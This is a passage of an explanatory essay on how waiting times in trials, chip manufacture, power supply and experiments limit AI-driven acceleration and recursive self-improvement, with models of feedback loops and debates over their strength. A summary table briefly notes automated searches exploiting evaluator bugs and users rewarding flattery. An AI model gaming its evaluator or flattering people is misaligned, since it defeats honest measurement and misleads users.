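Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs they test barely work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take one year.

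More effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. As with A/B tests, doubling the effect cuts the number of people needed to a quarter, which makes recruitment much faster. However, each patient must still take the drug for long enough to show a benefit, and detecting a rare side effect still takes just as many patients. One year might be enough to test a powerful drug against a fast-moving cancer, but not to show that a drug prevents dementia 15 years later, unless researchers had an earlier measurement (a surrogate endpoint) that reliably predicted dementia.

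In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls Amodei's reply flawed and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main limit on progress. The delays in developing rentosertib give her argument some support. Insilico had the molecule and a promising result in 2024, but the next trial took at least 20 months to begin.

Better drugs could also speed up medicine without shortening any trial. At a 7.9% success rate, companies start Phase 1 trials of almost 13 drugs for every one that regulators approve. If AI could pick only drugs that work, the same number of starts would produce almost 13 times as many approvals, more than the tenfold gain Amodei predicts. Companies would have to find patients for about four times as many Phase 3 trials, because fewer drugs would drop out earlier.

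## Chips and data centres

A new chip can help engineers design its successor, whereas a new drug rarely helps researchers find the next one faster. AI laboratories train and run their models on chips, so better or more plentiful chips lead to better models, which can speed up chip design. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) describe this loop in their announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI chip. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design, and the chip will run later models.

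OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is built for inference, or running finished models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. Jalapeño could still help OpenAI develop its next models by freeing other chips for training and by running the AI agents that assist researchers.

### Software, chip design and chip production

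Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that AI companies can improve their software, and can also get more computing power by buying more chips or using better ones. AI could speed up all three, but their cycle times are very different.

| What improves | What one turn involves | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Changing how models train or run, and testing the change on existing chips | Minutes for a code check, months for a full training run |
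| Chip design | Designing a chip, making it and installing it | Usually three to four years, or about two at the fastest |
| Chip production | Building factories, data centres and power supplies | Often several years |

Software improvements also spread faster than hardware improvements. A laboratory can copy a better program onto every chip it owns within days, while a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards.

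### From design to a working chip

Engineers first describe a chip's circuits in code. They then use simulation and mathematical proof to check that the circuits behave as intended, a step called *verification*. Other engineers work out where each component and wire will go. The design stage ends with *tape-out*, the release of the final design to the factory. Reaching tape-out usually takes two to three years for a high-performance chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*.

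The factory builds the chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each layer needs many steps of coating, exposing to light, etching and cleaning. ECIA, an electronics trade association, puts manufacturing time at 12 weeks to more than six months, and says final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. More machines let a factory process more wafers, but each wafer still has to go through every step in order, because each layer is built on the one below.

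The first chips made from a new design usually have faults. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey that included 320 people working on custom chips, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. Even so, only 5% of the chip projects in the survey succeeded with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30%, but the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the long decline is less certain than the recent one. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

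When a chip fails, engineers correct the design and the factory makes the chip again. If the fault affects only the upper wiring, the factory can finish partly made wafers it has set aside, which shortens the wait. Otherwise it has to start from bare silicon. If one fault was hiding another, finding the second can take months more.

### What a faster design stage saves

OpenAI and Broadcom say they went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly a record for a chip of this kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who visited OpenAI's laboratories, say that design work began in mid-2024 and that the project took about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. The accounts could both be right if the early months were spent on recruitment and planning.

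Nobody outside OpenAI and Broadcom knows how much of the speed came from AI. The companies also credit Broadcom's experience and close work between software and hardware engineers. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, cautions that it is unclear how much AI contributed to the design.

Shan and colleagues' dates put tape-out in about October or November 2025. Samples were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI planned to install the first systems by the end of that year. Design took nine months, and the wait from tape-out to installation would be longer, at roughly 14 months.

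Suppose a chip normally takes 24 months to design and then 14 months to reach its first data centre. The table shows what happens if only design gets faster. The last column adds six months for a second pass through the factory.

| Length of design stage | Total if the first chips work | Total with a second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 38 months | 44 months |
| 9 months | 23 months | 29 months |
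| 1 month | 15 months | 21 months |
| No time | 14 months | 20 months |

Cutting chip design from 24 months to nine makes that stage 2.7 times as fast but the whole cycle only 1.7 times as fast. Skipping verification may also save no time. If skipping three months of it raised the chance of a second pass by 50 percentage points, the expected delay would cancel the saving.

The 14 months include work as well as waiting, such as finding faults in the first samples, writing software for the chip and building the racks that hold it. OpenAI says its models helped engineers get the chip running and now help them program it. If AI made everything except manufacturing, assembly and testing instant, and the first chips worked, the cycle would take roughly four to eight months by ECIA's figures. That is about five to ten times as fast as the original 38 months.

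Companies can also overlap chip generations. Axios reports that OpenAI is well into developing its second chip and has begun planning a third. HotHardware reports that the second is due in 2028, with yearly updates afterwards. Overlapping lets new chips arrive more often than once per development cycle, but each design gains less from the one before, as with overlapping training runs.

### AlphaChip and its critics

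Google has used AI in chip design for longer than OpenAI has. Its AlphaChip system does *floorplanning*, the task of deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memory, should go. Google's paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) reported that floorplanning took engineers months and that its method could match or beat their layouts in under six hours.

AlphaChip places the large blocks one at a time on a grid, and a simpler method then positions the small components around them. Only then does the system receive a score. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises this approach for low sample efficiency, meaning that AlphaChip needs a great deal of practice to learn. The score is also a proxy measure, because working out a chip's real speed and power use takes far longer. In the published tests it was

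proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion,

where each term is on a standard scale and lower is better. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is.

Google has used the resulting layouts in its products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who helped create AlphaChip, list the number used in three Google AI chips in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024): 10 in a chip that taped out in August 2020, 15 in one that taped out in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, which taped out in October 2022. Google made Trillium generally available to cloud customers in December 2024, 26 months after tape-out, though it may have used the chip internally before then.

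*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) disputes that AlphaChip is better than older methods. Goldie and colleagues replied that an earlier version of this work had severely weakened AlphaChip by not training it on other chips beforehand, using a twentieth as many processes to collect practice data, and stopping training too soon. They added that the tests had used older kinds of chip, with larger components than Google's.

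Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the tests with the trained model that Google released in 2024. They collected data with nearly ten times as many processes as before, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs with smaller components. They compared the model mainly with *simulated annealing*, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts bad ones less and less often. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six of nine cases. The trained version of AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six of nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat the trained version in five of six cases.

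The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, show that the proxy can be badly misleading. Lower is better in every column. The last column is the total time by which signals arrive late across the whole chip.

| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire compared with human layout | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained version | 0.970 | 28% more | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 12% more | 3,013 |
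| Commercial software | 1.024 | 11% less | 356 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | – | 322 |

Annealing produced the layout with the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human layout was the reverse. Searching harder for a low proxy cost would not have fixed this mismatch. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* favours learning the score from experts' layouts instead, because a good layout depends on things the simple proxy formula omits, such as how power reaches each block.

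Neither side's evidence settles whether AlphaChip is better on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms prevent them from publishing the details, and the commercial programs have improved since. They also argue, reasonably, that Google wouldn't put poor layouts into a project worth billions of dollars to protect a research paper. Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough, but another method might have done as well or better.

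The dispute matters less for the pace of chip development than its bitterness suggests. On Cheng and colleagues' computers, AlphaChip took 64 hours for the BlackParrot design, annealing took 11 hours and the commercial software took 20 minutes. The human experts needed less than 12 hours for each design, so the months that Google cites probably include many rounds of revision on harder blocks. If floorplanning delayed a 38-month cycle by two months, eliminating that delay would shorten the cycle by only about 5%.

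### Factories, power and memory

Once a chip has been designed, a factory must have spare capacity to make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Jalapeño, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A company that orders more chips than existing factories can make may therefore have to wait more than three years for a new factory.

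Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. It started with an empty factory building and brought in gas turbines to supplement power from the grid. Connecting to the grid can take much longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. Those projects supply power, so the wait may differ for a data centre, which draws it, but a power plant built to serve a data centre may have to join the same queue.

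These projects can run at the same time, so the data centre can't open until the slowest one is finished. Suppose a chip takes 23 months from initial design to first use and its power supply takes 60. If a company starts both together, even designing the chip instantly wouldn't make the data centre open sooner. The company would do better to start on the power supply about three years before the chip.

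Memory was also scarce in 2026. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that surging demand for memory was cutting into Broadcom's profits on custom AI chips. Broadcom buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and designing processors faster does not increase the amount of memory those companies can supply.

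The available dates suggest that the shortages will ease gradually. In December 2025 Micron, another large memory maker, said it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* puts the planned completion of the whole programme at the end of 2029. Installing its 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, over three and a half years means adding almost three gigawatts a year. OpenAI's dates are one company's plans, though, and delays in power or memory could push them back.

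Better chip design can partly make up for a shortage of power. By OpenAI's own figures, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. The comparison used three language models and measured each system at its highest output. With such a gain, a data centre limited by its grid connection could do 50 to 90% more work of this kind without a larger connection.

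### Progress on the chips that already exist

AI can keep improving despite slow construction. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms let each unit of computing do three times as much. Together, these multiply *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better software, by about 11 a year. Without new chips, the software gains alone would still triple effective compute each year.

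Factories would also keep making chips even if they couldn't expand. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the computing power companies buy grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, so the latest year's purchases make up about 73% of everything bought so far. If purchases stayed at that level and no chips wore out, the total stock would grow by 73% the next year and 42% the year after. With software improving at the same rate as before, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 5.2 and then 4.3, which is much slower than a factor of 11 but still very fast.

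Forethought's estimate for software is higher, with the efficiency of language models doubling about every six months. This figure is a compromise between doubling times of roughly eight months for training models and four for running them. At that rate, software would become about five times as efficient in the 14 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and its planned first use.

However, laboratories were adding chips quickly while they made these software gains, and some of the gains may have depended on the extra experiments those chips allowed. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. A fixed stock would also stop the largest training runs from using ever more raw compute, which removes one reason for experiments to need more compute over time. But nobody has seen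 a leading laboratory improve its software for several years without more chips, so the estimates come from conditions quite unlike those they are meant to predict.

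## What the cases share, and how waiting time limits compounding

The table sets the seven cases side by side. Most of them contain loops of several lengths, so the cycle times are rough.

| Case | Time for one cycle | Cause of the wait | Do parallel tests help? | Quick proxy | How the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | Minutes to hours | Running each candidate | Yes, but the best programs build on earlier ones | An automated evaluator's score | The search exploits bugs in the evaluator |
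| AI laboratories | Hours for small runs, months for full ones | Training the model | Yes, until the chips run out | Small training runs | Some changes work differently in large models |
| Software for live users | Hours to months | Enough people must respond, and habits take time to form | Yes, until the users run out | Early clicks and ratings | People reward flattery or novelty |
| Self-driving cars and robots | Minutes for a robot's attempt, years to measure a car's death rate | Robots practise in real time, and fatal crashes are rare | Yes, with a larger fleet | Simulation and minor crashes | The simulator gets physics or behaviour wrong |
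| Automated laboratories | Minutes to days | Reactions and cell growth | Yes, but with fewer chances to learn | Automatic measurements | Software misidentifies the product |
| Drug development | About ten years | Recruitment, treatment and gaps between trials | More hospitals speed up recruitment only | Surrogate endpoints | The surrogate improves but patients don't |
| Chips and data centres | Two to four years, longer for factories | Manufacturing and construction | More machines raise output only | Circuit simulation and layout scores | Faults appear in the finished chip |

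In every case, AI speeds up choosing what to try much more than finding out whether it worked. Money can shorten the wait for enough users, miles or patients, because data can be collected from many people or machines at once. It does much less to shorten a process whose stages must happen in sequence, such as a year of treatment or the layer-by-layer production of a wafer. A proxy measure can avoid both kinds of wait, but it carries the risks listed in the last column.

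The speed-up formula treats each cycle separately. But when each improvement makes the next one quicker, a wait that hardly matters at first can eventually limit the pace.

### Fixed and proportional waits

Suppose AI improves in steps, and each step doubles the speed of work on the next. The first step takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. After n steps, the elapsed time is 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months. This total stays below 24 months however many steps follow, so in theory an unlimited number of improvements fit into two years.

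Now suppose something makes every step 50% longer, such as a staff shortage that affects all the work equally. The steps then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the total approaches 36 months. The acceleration arrives later but otherwise looks the same.

A fixed wait limits how short each step can get. If every step also needs two months of testing that AI can't shorten, the steps take 14 months, then 8, then 5 and so on, but never less than two.

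| Step | No extra wait (months) | Every step 50% longer | Two months added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.02 |
| Total for 10 steps | 24 | 36 | 44 |
| Total for 100 steps | 24 | 36 | 224 |

With the fixed wait, the total time has no finite limit, and the pace settles at one step every two months. The wait is easy to overlook because it takes up only a seventh of the first step, but by the fifth step it takes up almost three quarters.

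Progress therefore keeps accelerating under a proportional slowdown, but a fixed wait eventually ends the acceleration unless AI also shortens the wait. If AI cut the two-month wait by 10% at every step, the waits would add up to 20 months, and the total would again be finite, at 44 months. If AI could not cut the wait below one month, the pace would settle at one step a month.

Progress can still be very fast after the steps stop coming more quickly. If each step doubles what an AI system can do, one step every two months multiplies its ability by 64 in a year. If each step is also larger than the last, growth can keep speeding up even though the steps come at a constant rate.

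*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a fixed wait in each cycle of improvement prevents an AI's ability from reaching infinity by a definite date. Many models of AI progress assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, where A is the AI's ability. When r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This happens because every gain in the equation feeds back immediately. If A instead changes only at the end of each cycle, it can reach infinity by a definite date only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the cycles continue.

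The size of each gain then matters little. An AI with a constant cycle time would never reach a singularity, even if it multiplied its ability by a larger number each cycle. If each cycle took half as long as the last, as in the first column of the table, the AI would reach one just by adding the same small amount each time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the whole series takes four years.

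For real projects, the important question is how short the wait can get before something stops it from shrinking. Nobody expects A to become infinite, and the exact mathematical boundary has little practical meaning. Suppose the waits in the example shrank from two months to one, then to two thirds of a month, then to half a month, and so on. Their total would grow without limit, but the first million waits would add up to only about 29 months.

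*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers such a floor very likely. It notes that some feedback loops in AI systems, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the whole and would soon run out of gains. Better training methods take months to try, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The paper therefore predicts that growth will accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, then hold steady at a much faster rate than today's, and finally level off.

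### Burtsev's delay model

A laboratory whose AI saves a month of work gains little from it if the saving doesn't reach the next model, or if the next model is much harder to improve. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these effects with delay in one equation:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ.

Here x is the AI's research capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a rise of 0.01 means that AI can do a fixed set of research tasks for about 1% less. r is how productive research would be without help from AI, and f(x) falls as further progress gets harder. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost from AI. It depends on AI's capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes time τ to speed up research.

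Three quantities determine whether a small improvement grows or fades:

- The *recursive gain*, a, is how much a rise in capability could increase the productivity of later research.
- The *operational closure*, χ, is the share of that gain that survives evaluation, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- The *hardening rate*, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

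Together they give the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

The name comes from the study of epidemics, where R is the number of people each patient infects. Here, small improvements grow when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Suppose a 1% rise in capability could make research 4% more productive, but three quarters of that gain is realized. If the same rise also makes further progress 1.5% harder, R is 0.75 × 4 / 1.5 = 2.

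An AI can write better code than its users and have a large recursive gain but still have an R below 1, for example if reviewers can't keep up with its code. A laboratory can also raise R without a more capable model, by getting more of its AI's useful work into the next model.

The delay doesn't change whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast an improvement can grow. Imagine a laboratory that is slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If v is the speed at which capability is rising, the lead grows at a rate λ that satisfies

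λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ).

Dividing by vσ gives λ/(vσ) + 1 = R × e^(−λτ). If research becomes extremely fast, the first term almost vanishes, which leaves e^(λτ) = R, or

λ = ln(R)/τ.

At best, then, the lead is multiplied by R once per delay. With R = 2, it doubles every six months if the delay is six months, but only every five years if the delay is five years. The table shows how much speeding up research helps at each delay, still with R = 2.

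| Delay | Lead's yearly growth, vσ = 1 | Lead's yearly growth, vσ = 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times | 22,000 times | None |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| Five years | 1.12 times | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |

With a five-year delay, making research ten times as fast barely changes how quickly the lead grows. Shortening the delay would help far more.

The limit ln(R)/τ applies only to small leads, and only while R and the delay stay roughly constant. A very large lead would change both. The limit also doesn't apply to AI progress as a whole, because more researchers or chips can still increase the ordinary pace of work. Burtsev stresses that fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1, and that R can pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration.

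R may also fall again. In the version of the model that Burtsev simulates, progress gets harder as one way of building AI approaches its limit, so R eventually drops below 1 no matter how strong the feedback was. A new way of building AI could then raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev's simulations use a six-month delay, which he considers plausible but did not measure. He sets the baseline so that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a fixed level of broad competence, arrives in 2050 if AI doesn't help with research. Superintelligence, a higher level on the same scale, would follow 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tries, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months after that. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier than in the baseline, and superintelligence 22 years earlier.

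These dates aren't forecasts, because no one has directly measured the recursive gain or how fast research gets harder, and Burtsev chose values that would produce clearly different outcomes. The simulations are more useful for showing that feedback can save years of work without becoming self-sustaining.

Construction can hold AI back even when R is high. In one scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power doubles about every 2.8 years. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI level, it takes almost 16 years to grow to what superintelligence needs, while the software would be ready in about 12. Burtsev treats these hardware limits separately from R, although a lack of chips could also slow experiments and so weaken the feedback.

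Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. The combined R is then 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair although neither company could sustain them alone. Estimating R from one company's internal data could therefore miss part of the loop.

### The strength of the loop today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, is the best attempt to quantify the loop. They measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, then multiply the elasticities to find the strength of the whole loop. If the links have elasticities of 0.5, 3 and 0.4, for example, the product is 0.6, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6% improvement.

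If the product is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to his own. Cunningham and colleagues' equations include no delay, so they cover whether acceleration can sustain itself but not how quickly it would happen.

Their main loop has three links:

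- **From research to software.** The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into improving it. A given percentage gain in software has therefore needed about the same percentage increase in effort, which gives an elasticity of 1.
- **From software to capability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on how scores rise with training compute, a gain of one point takes roughly 15% better software.
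- **From capability to research.** This is how much one more point on the index increases research effort, and almost no direct evidence exists.

The first two links set a threshold for the third. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% better software, and maintaining the pace after that takes about 15% more research effort. If the new model adds more than that, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

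Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared and evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In Anthropic's later document on Claude Mythos Preview, staff report being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. A rate of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

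Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves. It also covers only people's work, and research needs experiments too. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast software improves relative to how fast research effort grows, and the same paper cites another estimate, by Anson Ho, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than before. If it grew fivefold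 a year while software only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The available data therefore don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

The paper gives other reasons to doubt both sides. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That suggests AI is starting to help choose experiments as well as write code. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If better software depends on ever more compute, such cancellations weaken the loop.

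Cunningham and colleagues also consider financial loops, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for chips and data, which make AI better still. These loops can make acceleration more likely, but they are slower than the software loop because building chips takes time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar view through different reasoning. It argues that acceleration is more likely than not from software alone, and very likely eventually if AI also improves chip technology and chip production.

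### Narrow and broad capabilities

A self-sustaining loop in AI research doesn't have to speed up everything AI is used for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which produce economic value more widely. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so they could keep accelerating while the broad ones improved slowly.

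Suppose every tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI much better at speeding up code, but raises its medical judgement score by ten points the first time, then five, then 2.5, and so on. That score would never rise by more than 20 points in total, however fast the software improved. Something like this could happen if medical judgement depends on data that arrive slowly. The cases in the table with trustworthy automatic scores are the most likely to accelerate first, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the same of mathematics, games and software development.

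The boundary isn't sharp, because coding is useful throughout the economy and faster AI research might produce new methods that help in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from much less data, which a system might find while optimizing only for benchmark scores.

AI may also speed up only part of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In both situations, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops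 when AI can't improve the remaining work.

They expect the largest gains in work that can be checked quickly, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in work that takes longer to check, such as designing new kinds of model. So even within an AI laboratory, slow feedback could make an otherwise self-sustaining acceleration temporary.

### Naam's estimate and the later evidence

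The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest. Their figures, a return of 9% against a threshold of 15%, imply that it would sustain itself at less than twice its current strength, while Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. The models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. Extending the METR trend to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives about four hours, 16 times the task length in OpenAI's records.

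Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI does research alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. Naam cites Anthropic's finding that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, although it completed none of them autonomously.

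Much of the disagreement could come from how people convert individual productivity into research effort. In a July post in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that coding agents alone make them more than twice as productive. The table shows how the result changes when the gain over the 16 points is twofold or fourfold, and when labour makes up all or half of what research needs, with the threshold kept at 15%.

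| Productivity gain | Labour's weight in research | Extra research effort per point | Product around the loop | Increase in strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | Half | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 2 times | Half | 2.2% | 0.14 | 7.1 times |

Cautious but reasonable assumptions are therefore enough to reach Naam's range.

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before favours the stronger estimates, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first gain. A loop with a product of 0.5 can therefore double the pace of software improvement and then stop accelerating. In general, a product P multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − P), as long as P is below 1 and outside inputs grow as before.

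By this formula, a product of 0.56 multiplies the pace by 2.3, while one of 0.14 raises it by only 16%. METR's central estimate, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, means that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8, which requires a product of about 0.44. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.24, and the product would be 0.19. The loop would then need to be about five times as strong to sustain itself, which is the low end of Naam's range. His estimate is still possible, but only if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused much less of it than METR thinks.

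This calculation could overestimate or underestimate the strength of the loop. Training compute did not speed up, so software must have sped up by more than the models did overall, which suggests a stronger loop. The later rounds of feedback also may not have arrived yet, in which case the pace will rise further even if the loop stays as it is. But if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, AI caused less of the speedup. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar objection from sceptics, who noted that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

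The later evidence also makes Cunningham and colleagues' 9% look out of date. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff credited the newest internal model with twice the productivity gain of Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the staff's answers imply a return above the threshold if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5. If labour is only half of what research needs, the difference would have to be less than 2.5 points. This evidence is too weak to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is consistent with the paper's prediction that the return is rising.

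Some sceptical forecasts have already proved too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Running more copies of an AI might strengthen the loop even without a better model. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this mostly lets a laboratory solve more problems at once. On harder problems, he finds that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, each extra copy would add less to research than the last, much as each extra parallel test adds less to a round. But he acknowledges that few experiments exist, and better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

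Better measurements could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI models. They need that figure to estimate the link with the weakest measurements. They suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling while the models kept improving, that would be early evidence of a fixed wait.

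## Whether better AI can avoid slow feedback

In Burtsev's simulations, the delay stays at six months however capable the AI becomes. But a better AI might need fewer real trials to learn the same thing, or might learn it in a simulator, and then the delay would matter less. People who forecast that AI will transform the economy within a few years usually assume something like this. Critics of those forecasts think AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use, and that greater intelligence does little to speed this up.

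### The speed-limit argument

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early version of the argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly was responding to a scenario in which such an AI designs new proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email, and has a working nanomachine two days later. He objects that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer model of a cell can run very fast, but checking it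 against a real cell takes as long as the cell's own processes do.

One part of that scenario has since come fairly close to happening. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Kelly was therefore right that the data had to come from experiments, but he may have underestimated how much AI could learn from past experiments.

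The main current version comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, with very large effects that take decades to arrive. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review that quotes the essay at length, describes four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In his slides, Narayanan illustrates the first three with language models, AI code editors, and people using AI to make simple apps. Each step depends on the one before it and produces feedback that improves the earlier ones.

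Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers must show that each improvement works on the road before the cars can collect harder examples, and this has taken more than two decades.

The argument has three premises:

1. Many useful skills depend on knowledge that exists only where people use those skills.
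2. Gathering this knowledge takes time, and people have to tolerate mistakes in the meantime.
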